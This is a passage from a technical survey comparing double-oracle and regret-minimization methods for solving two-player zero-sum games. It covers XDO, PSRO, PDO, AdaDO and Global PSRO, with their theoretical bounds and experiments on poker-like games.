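The general proof follows the same pattern. If player 2 has an action that player 1 lacks, player 2 can avoid a match by using it, and player 1's best response adds it. Otherwise, player 2's best response adds a new action, unless player 2 already has them all. Each round therefore adds an action for one of the players at every table.

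Chance can pick any table, so a best response to the restricted solution has to be best at each table separately. XDO therefore adds actions at all the tables in parallel. With n actions, it stops within 2n rounds (6 here), however many tables there are.

The general bound is much looser, at 40 rounds, because each player has five infostates before choosing an action and fifteen afterwards. Counting only the actions missing at the start gives a tighter limit of 21 rounds. The two players have ten decisions between them and lack two actions at each, so at most 20 rounds can add an action, and one last round adds none.

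PSRO's known upper bound for the same game is 2 × 3⁵ = 486 rounds, one for each pure strategy, but PSRO can finish much sooner. With alphabetical tie-breaking, it would add three plans, which play a, b and c respectively at every table. An equal mixture of these plans is an equilibrium, so PSRO would finish in five rounds, as XDO does.

XDO can need fewer rounds than PSRO when the reward for a match varies between tables and actions, so that each table needs its own proportions. The argument for XDO still holds, because it requires only that player 1 prefers a match to a miss. But by the dimension count described earlier, PSRO needs at least 11 rounds for some of these games.

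| Tables, with three actions each | XDO's maximum in this family | XDO's general bound | PSRO's minimum for some rewards | PSRO's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 40 | 11 | 486 |
| 10 | 6 | 80 | 21 | 118,098 |
| 128 | 6 | 1,024 | 257 | About 2 × 10⁶¹ |

With 128 tables, the proved gap between the methods in this family is therefore 6 rounds against 257, which is large but not exponential. Zhang and Sandholm's example in which double oracle is slow implies an exponential gap on game trees, but only with the worst possible starting strategies and tie-breaking.

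### Cloned actions and large supports

Suppose every action at the five tables comes in 20 identical copies, so players choose among 60 actions. Once a player has one copy of an action, the other 19 add nothing. McAleer and colleagues proved that XDO still adds at most six actions per player at each table, the same limit as without copies. CFR has to keep a regret total for each of the 60.

Copies are even more costly when players move several times, because each copy leads to its own branch of the tree. Tang and colleagues ran XDO on Leduc poker and on a version with two copies of every action. By their count, duplication enlarged the game from 9,457 to 468,517 infosets, roughly fiftyfold, but the number of restricted games rose only from 16 to 17. (These appear to be counts of tree positions. The same list gives 58 for Kuhn poker, which has 58 positions but only 12 infostates.)

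Cloning favours XDO over CFR and fictitious play, but not particularly over PSRO. The size of PSRO's table also depends on how many plans it has collected, not on how many actions the game offers. *Supplementary Materials For XDO* therefore predicts that cloning will leave the performance of XDO and PSRO largely unchanged.

Real games rarely have exact copies, but many have actions that no equilibrium needs. Leaving out a few actions at every decision can greatly shrink the game tree. Ten successive moves with three actions each lead to 59,049 endpoints, while ten with two actions each lead to 1,024, less than 2 percent as many.

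This saving disappears if every equilibrium uses most of the actions. XDO must then add nearly every action before it can stop, so it solves a series of smaller restricted trees and ends with one that is almost the full game. Running CFR on the full game from the start would avoid solving the smaller trees. In a game with two actions per decision, the restricted tree can become the full game immediately, because two plans that disagree at every decision together include every action.

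XDO also needs a minimum number of rounds, because each plan contributes one action per infostate. If every equilibrium mixes twelve actions at some decision, XDO needs at least twelve plans. Bošanský and colleagues therefore conjecture that double oracle suits long games better than short games with many options. In a long game, one best response can add useful actions at many successive decisions.

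A small support doesn't guarantee speed either, because the algorithm still has to find the right actions and may add many others first.

### The cost inside each round

The linear bound counts only best responses, not the inner iterations that CFR needs for each restricted tree, and this is the main criticism of XDO. Tang and colleagues (2023) added up both kinds of work and found that the total includes a term that grows as 4ᵏ, where k is the number of restricted games.

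The term comes from XDO's stopping threshold for CFR. Let A be the largest number of actions at any infostate and I the total number of infostates. CFR's error after T iterations is at most of order I√A/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes at most of order AI²/ε² iterations. Halving ε makes this four times as large. If the threshold starts at ε₀ and halves after every restricted game, the bound for game j is

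4ʲ × AI²/ε₀².

After ten halvings, the factor is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. XDO would have needed only about ten best responses per player, but the last restricted game could take about a million times as many CFR iterations as a game of the same size would at the original threshold.

The proof of XDO's linear bound works with a fixed ε, so the threshold doesn't have to shrink. Each round only has to solve its restricted game accurately enough for a profitable best response to contain a new action. The criticism therefore concerns one schedule, in which ε is halved, and the sources disagree about whether XDO used it. Tang and colleagues took the halving from XDO's official code, but *Supplementary Materials For XDO* reports that in the experiments with exact best responses, ε started at 0.35 and was multiplied by 0.98 after each round.

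The difference between these two schedules is enormous:

| Restricted games | Factor with halving | Factor with multiplication by 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 million | 1.5 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 1.9 |
| 34 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 57 |

The values 16 and 34 come from Tang and colleagues (2023), who counted the restricted games XDO used to solve Leduc poker and Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game, to an exploitability of 0.001. The slower schedule also grows exponentially eventually, and its factor passes 10¹⁷ after 1,000 games, but this growth would not be noticeable in a run with a few dozen restricted games.

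The supplement also describes a second stopping condition, under which CFR runs until the strategies are less exploitable within the restricted tree than in the full game. At that point at least one player's best response must use an action from outside the tree, so XDO never completes a round without expanding the tree. If the tree already contains all the actions needed for an equilibrium, CFR keeps improving the solution.

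Even for the halving schedule, the factor of 4ᵏ overstates the waste, because the user wanted some of the extra accuracy anyway. Going from 0.35 to 0.001 takes between eight and nine halvings. After 16 halvings the threshold is about 0.000005, nearly 190 times finer than necessary. By CFR's bound, reaching it takes about 35,000 times as many iterations as stopping at 0.001, which is still a serious waste but far less than a factor of 4.3 billion.

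A simple remedy is to stop lowering the threshold once it reaches the accuracy the user wants. Each restricted game then takes at most order AI²/ε² iterations, and k games take at most k times as many. This removes the exponential term, while the number of best responses stays linear. The neural version of XDO has such a floor, and ε never falls below 0.05 in its poker experiments.

Tang and colleagues also say that XDO needs "at least" the work in the 4ᵏ term, but their proof does not establish this. They derived the term from CFR's worst-case guarantee, and CFR usually does better than that. If CFR's error fell in proportion to 1/T, for example, each halving would only double the work. The paper does not construct a game on which XDO with halving takes exponentially long.

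### Choosing when to compute a best response

Solving an early restricted game accurately is still wasteful, since XDO discards the solution as soon as the tree grows. Tang and colleagues therefore proposed methods that look for new actions before the restricted game is solved. Their general framework, regret-minimizing double oracle, repeats three steps:

1. Run one CFR iteration on the current restricted tree.
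2. After every m iterations, compute best responses to the average strategies since this tree came into use.
3. If the best responses contain new actions, add them and start CFR again on the larger tree. Otherwise continue with the same tree.

The number m can differ from one restricted game to the next. Setting it to 1 gives XODO, an extensive-form version of the method that Dinh, McAleer and colleagues introduced for games written as tables in *Online Double Oracle* (2022). The original method updates the weights of its strategies once, then looks for a new best response. It has low regret against any opponent, so a player can use it to exploit an opponent who is not playing an equilibrium strategy. XODO replaces the weight update with a CFR iteration and outputs the average over the entire run, including the early restricted games.

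Periodic double oracle (PDO) sets m to a constant c, such as 50 or 100, and outputs the average from the last restricted game only. To prove its bound, suppose CFR has solved the current tree to within ε by the next check. If the best responses contain a new action, the tree grows. Otherwise, they lie within the tree, where neither player can gain more than ε, so the strategies are an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game. Each restricted game therefore lasts at most as long as CFR needs to reach ε, plus the wait until the next check.

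The difficulty with PDO is choosing c, because a good value for a small game may be a poor one for a large game. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*, introduced adaptive double oracle (AdaDO), which calculates m from the size of the current tree. Frequent checks cost more best responses, while rare checks cost more CFR iterations after the tree has stopped being useful. In a tree with X infostates, the bound contains the terms

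AX³/(ε²m) + Xm.

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at m = √A × X/ε.

The table gives the bounds from the 2024 paper without constants or logarithmic factors. X is now the number of infostates in the final restricted tree, and the last column is the number of CFR iterations divided by m.

| Algorithm | CFR iterations between best responses | Bound on game steps | Bound on best responses per player |
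|---|---|---|---|
| XDO with halving | Until the error is below ε₀/2ʲ | kAX³/ε² + 4ᵏAX³/ε₀² | k |
| XODO | 1 | k²X³/ε² | k²X²/ε² |
| PDO | c | kAX³/ε² + ckX + kAX³/(cε²) | kAX²/(cε²) |
| AdaDO | √A × X/ε | kAX³/ε² + 2k√A × X²/ε | k√A × X/ε |
| CFR on the full game | No best responses | AI³/ε² | 0 |

Tang and colleagues (2024) write that AdaDO matches the lower bound of their framework. This means its m minimizes their upper bound. Other methods, or even other values of m, could still be faster on actual games. Choosing m this way also improves the bound only slightly, because the first term does not depend on m and is usually by far the largest.

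With three actions, 1,000 infostates and a target of 0.01, AdaDO's formula gives a wait of about 173,000 CFR iterations between best responses, far more than the 50 or 100 that worked for PDO. The authors acknowledge that CFR may need many fewer iterations than the theory allows, so the practical version of AdaDO multiplies m by a constant of at most 1. It also computes a best response early if exploitability has almost stopped falling.

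Another weakness of the formulas is that they count a best response as X game steps, as if the oracle searched only the restricted tree. The oracle also has to consider actions outside that tree, and the 2024 paper states that an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game. The 2023 paper counted the full game. Suppose the final tree has 1,000 infostates out of a million. A best response can then take as much computation as 1,000 CFR iterations, and if PDO computes one after every 100 iterations, it uses about ten times as much computation on best responses as on CFR. The formulas therefore make double oracle look too fast when the final tree is a small part of the game, which is when it should be most useful.

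With that reservation, the bounds roughly favor PDO or AdaDO over CFR when kX³ is smaller than I³. With 16 restricted games, the final tree would have to contain fewer than about 40 percent of the infostates, and with 34, fewer than about 31 percent. This condition compares worst-case guarantees, so it does not predict which method will perform better on a particular game.

The factor k appears in all these bounds because CFR starts from scratch on each new tree. Tang and colleagues (2024) also tried a warm start, which keeps the regrets for the old actions and gives new actions a small positive starting value. They could not prove that this removes the factor, because the set of infostates and actions changes from one tree to the next.

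Another variant samples single lines of play in each iteration instead of going through the entire restricted tree. If H is the length of the longest line of play, this changes the leading term from kAX³/ε² to kAHX²/ε², which is much smaller when H is much smaller than X. The guarantee then holds only with high probability.

PDO and AdaDO reduce the total work by computing more best responses than XDO. In the example with 1,000 infostates and 16 restricted games, XDO computes 16 per player. The bounds are about 2.8 million for AdaDO and about 4.8 billion for PDO with c = 100. Actual runs need far fewer, but even a run of 10,000 CFR iterations would include 100 best responses per player under PDO. These take little computation when each is one pass through a small tree. If a reinforcement-learning agent had to learn each one from scratch, PDO would need 100 training runs per player, and computing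 fewer best responses, as XDO does, could save more work than the extra CFR iterations add.

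## Experiments with exact best responses in small games

If a game is small enough to store, a program can compute best responses and exploitability exactly. The oracle then makes no errors, so any slowness has to come from which strategies the outer algorithm adds, how it mixes them, and how much computation it uses on each restricted game.

### The main test games

Leduc poker, the six-card game from the NFSP experiments, has a game tree with 9,457 positions. A player whose private card matches the public card wins the pot. If neither player has a match, the higher private card wins.

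Duplicated-action Leduc has 468,517 positions and two identical copies of every action, so at least half the actions at every decision are unnecessary.

Oshi-Zumo is a bidding game in which both players start with four coins and bid some of them simultaneously. The higher bidder pushes a token one space towards the opponent, and both players lose the coins they bid. A player wins by pushing the token off the opponent's end of the board, or by having it on the opponent's side when the coins or turns run out. McAleer and colleagues used a board with 3 spaces, while Tang and colleagues (2023) used one with 13, so their results for this game are not directly comparable.

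### Counting best responses on Leduc

McAleer and colleagues ran four algorithms on ordinary Leduc with exact best responses. After 150 iterations, PSRO was still clearly more exploitable than XDO was after 7. PSRO needed over 20 times as many iterations as XDO to reach an exploitability of 0.1.

Extensive-form fictitious play did about as well as PSRO. Its average strategy is equivalent to drawing one of its past best responses at random before the game, so, like PSRO, it mixes complete plans. Sequence-form double oracle fell between these two methods and XDO, because each of its best responses adds fewer actions to the restricted tree than XDO's do.

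PSRO was also handicapped by noisy payoff estimates, a problem unrelated to its outer algorithm. It used exact best responses but estimated each entry in its payoff table from only 100 simulated games. If the result of a single game typically varies by 3 chips, each estimate is typically off by about 0.3 chips, three times the exploitability XDO reached.

A newer experiment suggests this noise was not the main reason PSRO fell behind. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary double oracle on Leduc in a tabular implementation, along with three methods that adjust their mixtures gradually. They divide payoffs by 13 and report half the sum of the players' gains, so multiplying their numbers by 26 gives the summed exploitability in chips.

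| Method | Reported value after 200 best responses per player | Summed exploitability in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | 0.00481 | 0.13 |
| Virtual Double Oracle | 0.00969 | 0.25 |
| A method resembling fictitious play | 0.0133 | 0.35 |
| Online Double Oracle | 0.0142 | 0.37 |

Even here, double oracle had not reached 0.1 after 200 best responses per player, which is consistent with XDO's large lead. Heinrich and Silver found that exact fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach 0.12. Double oracle needs about 200 for a similar result, and XDO would need at most about 10 if the ratio of 20 also holds for these runs. Double oracle was well ahead of the method resembling fictitious play, so sampling noise may explain why PSRO had no such lead in the earlier experiment.

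### Counting the positions visited

Because seven iterations of XDO can include thousands of updates inside the restricted games, McAleer and colleagues also measured exploitability against the number of game states visited. They solved XDO's restricted games with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero. They compared XDO with sequence-form double oracle, with CFR+ on the full game, and with Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR), which samples part of the tree in each iteration.

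On duplicated-action Leduc, XDO reached lower exploitability than the other three methods for the same number of states. It also beat them on Oshi-Zumo, but its lead over CFR+ was smaller.

The result on duplicated-action Leduc depends partly on how the oracle breaks ties. Two copies of an action are always equally good. An oracle that always picks the first copy never adds the second, so the restricted tree can never grow larger than the ordinary Leduc tree. When the oracle instead chose randomly among best responses, XDO still beat CFR+, but by less. If best responses call at some infostate in five different rounds and pick a copy at random each time, both copies enter the restricted tree with probability 15/16, and CFR+ then has to process both.

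Similar caution applies to the running times on the perturbed matching-pennies games, where PSRO fell far behind XDO and CFR as the number of tables grew. *Supplementary Materials For XDO* describes adding a random number between −1 and 1 to each payoff for a match so that every table had its own equilibrium.

These games are a good test of mixing at every decision, but XDO cannot save work in them by leaving actions out. Every action has positive probability at equilibrium, so XDO's restricted tree has to grow into the full game. The experiment therefore supports XDO over PSRO, but it gives no reason to prefer XDO to CFR.

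### How much work the best responses take

Tang and colleagues (2023) point out that the XDO paper did not count the states visited while computing best responses. Earlier timings by Bošanský and colleagues show that these computations can take most of the total running time. They compared sequence-form double oracle with a linear program for the full game on three kinds of game. In the search game, two patrol units try to catch an evader crossing a graph. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players cannot see each other's marks. The third is a poker game like Leduc but with more cards, raises and bet sizes. The table shows their fastest double-oracle variant on one version of each game.

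| | Search game | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the full linear program | 352 seconds | Ran out of memory | 278 seconds |
| Time for double oracle | 21 seconds | 4.9 hours | 183 seconds |
| Best responses computed | 209 | 591 | 267 |
| Share of time spent on best responses | 77% | 83% | 26% |
| Share of each player's sequences added | 13% and 0.25% | 0.65% and 0.20% | About 1.8% each |

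Phantom tic-tac-toe has about a billion positions, and CFR ran out of memory on it too. In poker, solving the restricted games took about 60 percent of the running time. Double oracle tended to be slower than the full linear program when the game grew by adding bet sizes instead of rounds of raising, but it still solved the largest version, on which the linear program ran out of memory.

The fastest variant computed a best response for only one player per iteration, choosing the player with the worse bound on the game's value. In the search game, this took 209 best responses. The variant that updated both players took 187 iterations, but 374 best responses. Iteration counts from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same number of best responses.

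In duplicated-action Leduc, a best response searches all 468,517 positions, while a restricted tree with only one copy of each action has at most 9,457. One best response therefore takes about as much work as 50 passes through the restricted tree. Tang and colleagues counted 17 restricted games when XDO ran on this game, so its best responses would add about 17 passes through the full tree per player, much less work than running CFR+ on the full game for several hundred iterations.

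XDO's second stopping condition could add much more computation. It compares exploitability in the restricted game with exploitability in the full game, so every check requires another search of the full tree. A count that leaves out best responses also leaves out these checks, which gives XDO an advantage over CFR+ on the full game.

### Periodic double oracle against XDO

Tang and colleagues (2023) included best-response work when they tested PDO. With a period of 50 CFR+ iterations between best responses, they found:

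| Game | PDO compared with XDO | PDO compared with CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Much better | Slightly better late in the run |
| Duplicated-action Leduc | Much better | Much better from early on |
| Oshi-Zumo | Faster overall and more stable | Better late in the run |

PDO also beat XDO by a wide margin on a version of Kuhn poker with a larger pot and on Sequential Blotto. XDO had been the best method in its own paper, but PDO beat it on all five games.

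The change in accounting cannot explain XDO's losses to PDO, because PDO computes best responses more often and counting that computation should hurt it more. A likelier cause is that Tang and colleagues halved XDO's error threshold after every restricted game, instead of using the much slower schedule that the XDO paper reports. These experiments therefore show that PDO beats XDO with halving, but not how it compares with XDO on the slower schedule.

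Counting the computation spent on best responses matters for the comparison with CFR+, which computes none. XDO's original lead over CFR+ was smaller on Oshi-Zumo than on duplicated-action Leduc, so it is less certain to hold on Oshi-Zumo once all of that computation is counted.

Sequential Blotto is a weak test of practical value because backward induction would solve the game exactly in one pass. Players take turns placing forces of different strengths, and the difference in strength decides each of two battles. Neither player has hidden information, and with 25 forces per player, the whole tree has only about 376,000 positions. XDO was still much more exploitable than PDO after visiting more than a million infostates.

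Tang and colleagues also compared periods of 1, 10, 50 and 100 by running time. Periods of 50 and 100 worked best on Leduc, and 50 was fastest on duplicated-action Leduc. On Oshi-Zumo, long periods slowed early progress but led to the lowest final exploitability.

With a period of 1, PDO differs from XODO only in leaving the early restricted games out of its average. PDO converged faster, probably because those games contribute poor strategies to XODO's average.

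### Adaptive double oracle and warm starts

Tang and colleagues (2024) compared AdaDO with PDO at a period of 100. They also ran Linear CFR, a variant of CFR that gives later iterations more weight. Their counts again include best responses.

AdaDO reduced exploitability faster than both methods on Leduc, duplicated-action Leduc, Sequential Blotto and the large-pot version of Kuhn poker. In the other games, its final exploitability was the same order of magnitude as PDO's. At best, AdaDO's exploitability was less than a tenth of Linear CFR's. The advantage of double oracle often appears only at high accuracy. In Leduc and Oshi-Zumo, Linear CFR was sometimes ahead of PDO early on, but PDO reached an exploitability of 0.0001 sooner.

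Keeping the old regrets when the tree grows (a warm start) helped greatly on Sequential Blotto, large-pot Kuhn and a ten-card version of Leduc. On large-pot Kuhn, PDO and AdaDO became more than 10⁸ times less exploitable than Linear CFR. Warm starts made little difference in the other games.

The paper presents AdaDO as a way to avoid tuning the period, but the practical version has three settings of its own: a factor that shortens the period, a tolerance for stopping early, and the interval between checks for early stopping. These checks use exploitability. The paper excludes the work of computing exploitability from its counts, but doesn't specify whether this exclusion covers the checks. If it does, the counts leave out some of the work AdaDO does to decide when to stop early.

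They also compared MCCFR with versions of PDO and AdaDO that sample lines of play inside the restricted game. The table gives the average number of positions visited, in millions.

| Game and target exploitability | Sampled PDO | Sampled AdaDO | MCCFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-pot Kuhn, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Large-pot Kuhn, 0.005 | 3.62 | 1.68 | 43.05 |
| Ordinary Kuhn, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.043 |
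| Ordinary Kuhn, 0.0003 | 95.48 | 34.59 | 87.79 |

The largest gap, 1.68 million against 43.05 million, is uncertain because the spread of the MCCFR runs was about 45 million, which is more than their average. The games are also extremely small. Ordinary Kuhn has only 58 positions, so even the best method made as many visits as about 600,000 passes through the whole tree.

### Few useful actions and cheap, perfect responses

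Double oracle's biggest lead over CFR+ came in duplicated-action Leduc, where researchers had added useless actions. In ordinary Leduc, PDO's lead was slight. Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how many actions PDO's strategies used when they first reached an exploitability of 0.001. At some infostates, these strategies used only a third of the actions in Leduc and a quarter in Oshi-Zumo. But their average over all infostates was not much lower than that of Linear CFR, which used every action at every infostate.

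That comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. Linear CFR starts by playing every action with equal probability, and this first iteration stays in its average strategy, so an action can count as used even if its probability is almost zero.

An exact best response in Leduc also takes only one pass through the game tree, which requires far less computation than learning one. This especially helps PDO and AdaDO, because they compute so many best responses.

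Errors in the best responses can also change which method is better. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding errors to an exact oracle in two ways. In one version, the oracle replaced the best action with a random one with probability 0.1 at each infostate. In the other, it computed an exact best response to ten strategies sampled from the opponent's mixture rather than the whole mixture.

With exact responses, Virtual Double Oracle was less exploitable than Online Double Oracle on Leduc, but with either damaged oracle it was more exploitable on both Leduc and Goofspiel-4, a small card-bidding game. The paper suggests that Virtual Double Oracle relies too heavily on early, noisy responses because it weights strategies by their payoff against the opponent's entire past play. On both games, dividing the influence of this history by 50 gave the lowest exploitability of the methods compared.

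## Experiments with learned best responses

XDO needed far fewer best responses on Leduc poker, which should matter even more when each one takes tens of thousands of games to train. But learned methods also play games to solve restricted games and fill in payoff tables, so training fewer best responses may not greatly reduce the total number of games played.

### Choosing a stored policy at every decision

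Neural XDO (NXDO), from the same paper as XDO, is its learned version. Instead of limiting the actions at each infostate, NXDO's restricted game has the player pick one of the stored policies there, and that policy chooses the action. A player with five stored policies therefore has five options at every decision, even if the game offers a continuous range of actions. Each round has three steps:

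1. NFSP learns an approximate equilibrium of the restricted game by playing it.
2. For each player, a reinforcement-learning agent trains against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, with all of the game's actions available.
3. The two new policies join the populations, so each player has one more option at every decision.

McAleer and colleagues point out that as the number of options grows, the restricted game can eventually become harder to solve than the original. For games with finitely many actions, they also tested a variant that tracks the actual actions, as tabular XDO does.

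McAleer and colleagues compared NXDO with PSRO and NFSP on a version of Leduc with 20 copies of every action, which gives a player up to 60 choices instead of three. NXDO was less exploitable than both after the same number of games, but its lead was smaller than XDO's had been in the tabular experiments. They attribute the smaller lead to the large share of NXDO's games that go to solving the restricted games with NFSP.

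The training budgets show how large that share can be. Each best response trained for 40,000 to 100,000 games, ending early if its average payoff stopped improving. NFSP trained for at least 200,000 games on each restricted game, the maximum for two best responses combined. To save games, McAleer and colleagues used an untrained network instead of a solution in the first seven rounds, when adding policies helps more than accurately solving a tiny restricted game.

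NXDO still needed far fewer rounds than PSRO. However, it was less competitive on ordinary Kuhn and Leduc poker. These games have so few useful strategies that training nearly all of them takes little time compared with solving NXDO's restricted games. NFSP also reached low exploitability quickly in these games, partly because they have few actions.

**The Loss Game.** McAleer and colleagues designed another test to require mixing at many infostates. Two players adjust a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d for ten steps. At each step both players see the numbers, and each adds a bounded amount to every one of them. Player 1 then receives the value of a fixed function L, and player 2 loses the same amount. The two versions use

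L = sin x₁ + sin x₂ (2 dimensions)

L = sin(x₁ + … + x₁₆) + (sin x₁ + … + sin x₁₆)/16 (16 dimensions).

NFSP needs a finite list of actions, so the experiments with the two-dimensional game used 10 or 100 steps per dimension, giving 100 or 10,000 actions. In 16 dimensions, even ten steps per dimension would give 10¹⁶ actions. NXDO had lower estimated exploitability than PSRO and NFSP in two dimensions, and lower than PSRO in 16.

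The trained strategies also played each other in the two-dimensional game, where a player could win at most 20 points per game. After 20 million training games, NXDO beat PSRO by an average of 0.26 points per game. NXDO beat NFSP by 1.28 points, and PSRO beat NFSP by 1.26. Most of NXDO's margin over NFSP therefore probably comes from features it shares with PSRO, such as continuous actions, rather than from choosing a policy at every decision.

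The computation needed to solve the restricted games grew quickly here as well. After five rounds without a solution, NFSP received a million moves (100,000 games) for the next restricted game and 50 percent more in each later round. Ten rounds later, its budget for a single round is about 5.8 million games, while best-response training still stops after at most 100,000. Other reasonable schedules gave similar results.

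### Responding to a mixture that is hard to exploit

PSRO usually trains against a restricted equilibrium, which is computed without strategies outside the population. In the second round of the rock-paper-scissors run, for example, that equilibrium was to always play Paper. A mixture of one third Rock and two thirds Paper is much safer. Paper and Scissors each earn one third against it and Rock loses, so the summed exploitability is 0.67.

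The lowest exploitability that any mixture over a population can achieve is its population exploitability. If Π is the pair of populations and Δ(Π) the set of mixtures over them,

PE(Π) = min over σ in Δ(Π) of exploitability(σ).

In the rock-paper-scissors run, population exploitability falls from 2 to 0.67 to 0, while the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium stays at 2 until the last round. Population exploitability cannot rise as the population grows, because every earlier mixture remains available.

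In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) output the least exploitable mixture and compute the next best response against it. A user can then stop at any time without getting a worse strategy than an earlier round produced. In their three-action example, the second round of double oracle raises exploitability from 2 to 4, while the exact version of the new method lowers it from 2 to 1.33.

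Even with an exact oracle, the method has to add a best response that is not yet in the population, if one exists. For example, Paper and Scissors are equally good responses to a mix of one third Rock and two thirds Paper. If the oracle returns Paper again, the population does not change and exploitability stays at 0.67. McAleer and colleagues warn that a learning agent may have difficulty finding a new response here.

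Finding the least exploitable mixture normally takes many best responses, because the opponent's best response changes as the mixture changes. In the exact experiments on Leduc, each round used 100 updates of the best response. Anytime PSRO replaces these with a single agent that keeps learning:

1. Give all of a player's stored policies equal weight.
2. Train an opposing agent briefly against this mixture.
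3. Shift weight towards the stored policies that do best against the agent.
4. Alternate between the second and third steps until the round's training budget runs out, then add the agent to the opponent's population.

The method does this for both players. It takes the payoffs for the third step from recent training games, so it needs no payoff table. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply, because the agent is never an exact best response to the changing mixture.

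With deep reinforcement learning, Anytime PSRO and PSRO performed about equally well on Leduc, but Anytime PSRO's exploitability fluctuated less. Anytime PSRO beat PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel, a much larger game. The two differed most in a game with continuous actions, chosen because PSRO does poorly on it. PSRO's exploitability rose so often that it took about five million games, enough to train 50 best responses, to return to the level of a random starting policy. Anytime PSRO's exploitability rarely rose and stayed below PSRO's throughout.

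### Adding a policy that already mixes

A better target does not by itself reduce the number of policies required to reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, any method that adds only pure strategies has to add all three moves, whereas adding a single policy that plays each move one third of the time would bring population exploitability to zero.

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) base *Self-Play PSRO* on this idea. They illustrate it with a six-move version of rock-paper-scissors and say that its equilibrium mixes all six moves. But their payoff table also has an equilibrium that mixes only the first, third and fifth moves, in equal proportions, so three-move rock-paper-scissors is the clearer example.

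The ideal policy to add would be an equilibrium strategy, but finding one is the original problem. Self-Play PSRO tries to approximate one during each round of Anytime PSRO. While the opposing agent learns to beat a player's mixture, a new policy for that player learns to beat the agent. The new policy is also part of the mixture, so the agent has to respond to it too. At the end of the round, the method adds the new policy's average over the round, along with the usual best response.

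The average comes from a network that imitates the new policy's past actions, much as NFSP's average-policy network does. The new policy can learn off-policy from games that the method already plays, so it needs more computation but no extra games.

McAleer and colleagues tested the method with deep reinforcement learning on the bluffing game Liar's Dice, Battleship with a two-by-two board, and four rounds of rock-paper-scissors. It was less exploitable than PSRO and Anytime PSRO after the same number of games, particularly early on. Adding the new policy's final version instead of its average also beat both earlier methods, but by less, so some of the gain comes from having an additional policy and some from averaging.

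Self-Play PSRO also did much better than Anytime PSRO on Leduc with tabular Q-learning, but the comparison was uneven. Self-Play PSRO was tuned on this game and given about 800,000 training games per round, while Anytime PSRO kept the settings from its own paper and had 500,000.

Self-Play PSRO's exploitability tends to level off higher than Anytime PSRO's and can even rise slightly. Finding good weights is harder when one of the policies is still changing, and the new policy may turn out to be useless. The experiments therefore switch to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, but there is no principled rule for when to do so.

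### Training sixteen candidates and keeping one

Anytime PSRO still adds its best response without checking how much it improves the population. Zhang and colleagues, whose worst-case theorems show the limits of relying on the restricted table, developed Global PSRO to make this check. In each round it does the following:

1. Form 16 mixtures over the current population. One is the restricted equilibrium, and the other 15 have random weights.
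2. Train a response to each mixture. These are the candidates.
3. Estimate what the population exploitability would be after adding each candidate, using the procedure from Anytime PSRO.
4. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, together with the opposing agent from the third step that trained against the expanded population.

A candidate can seem good just because the agent testing it is weak. Suppose the old population's exploitability is 0.30, and the estimate with a new candidate is 0.20. If the new mixture gives the candidate no weight, it uses only old policies, so its true exploitability cannot be below 0.30. Global PSRO therefore ranks candidates by a corrected score:

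score = new estimate + (1 − p) × (old estimate − u).

Here p is the candidate's weight in the new mixture, and u is what the testing agent earns against the old population's mixture. If p is 0 and u is 0.20, the score is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and the apparent improvement disappears. If the new mixture plays only the candidate, p is 1 and there is no correction.

Training 16 candidates separately, including those later discarded, would use up the budget of game steps quickly. In 13-card Goofspiel, one ordinary best response trains for 2.4 million steps. At that rate, 16 candidates and 16 tests would take 76.8 million steps per round, so the full budget of 153.6 million would cover only two rounds.

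Global PSRO avoids this by training one network for all 16 candidates. The network receives the opponent's mixture as an additional input and learns to respond differently to each one. A second network does the same for the tests. Each network trains for 2.4 million steps, an average of 150,000 per mixture. A round therefore takes 4.8 million steps and adds two policies, so the training per added policy is the same as in ordinary PSRO.

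The table gives estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, measured as the average of the two players' gains. The budget includes the discarded candidates, their tests and the games for the payoff table. NeuPL is an earlier method that stores the population in one network. Its row shows the best of its four versions.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
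| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL, best version | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |

After 38.4 million steps, Global PSRO had reached 0.160, lower than ordinary PSRO reached with four times as many steps. So in this game, adding fewer policies did mean less training, even counting the discarded candidates. However, the saving depends on sharing one network, and the count of game steps excludes the extra computation for updating 16 mixtures and conditioning the networks on them.

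NeuPL also shares a network and was ahead at the smallest budget, but it improved much less afterwards. Sharing alone therefore does not explain Global PSRO's final lead. An experiment on smaller games supports this, as performance dropped sharply when the same candidates were trained but one was chosen at random. Replacing the estimates with exact population exploitability improved the results only modestly, so the estimates were good enough to choose useful candidates in these games.

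Global PSRO also had the lowest exploitability on Leduc and Liar's Dice. On Kuhn poker, PSRO with the restricted equilibrium was slightly better, probably because the game is so small that a few policies cover most of it.

### Avoiding the payoff table

*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that avoids the work of filling in PSRO's payoff table. Like Anytime PSRO, which appeared at about the same time, the method adjusts a mixture over stored policies while an opposing agent learns to beat that mixture.

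Efficient PSRO also trains several policies in parallel. They form a queue, and each one plays against the finished policies and any unfinished ones ahead of it. A new round starts from the previous round's network and mixture weights chosen to preserve what the players have learned.

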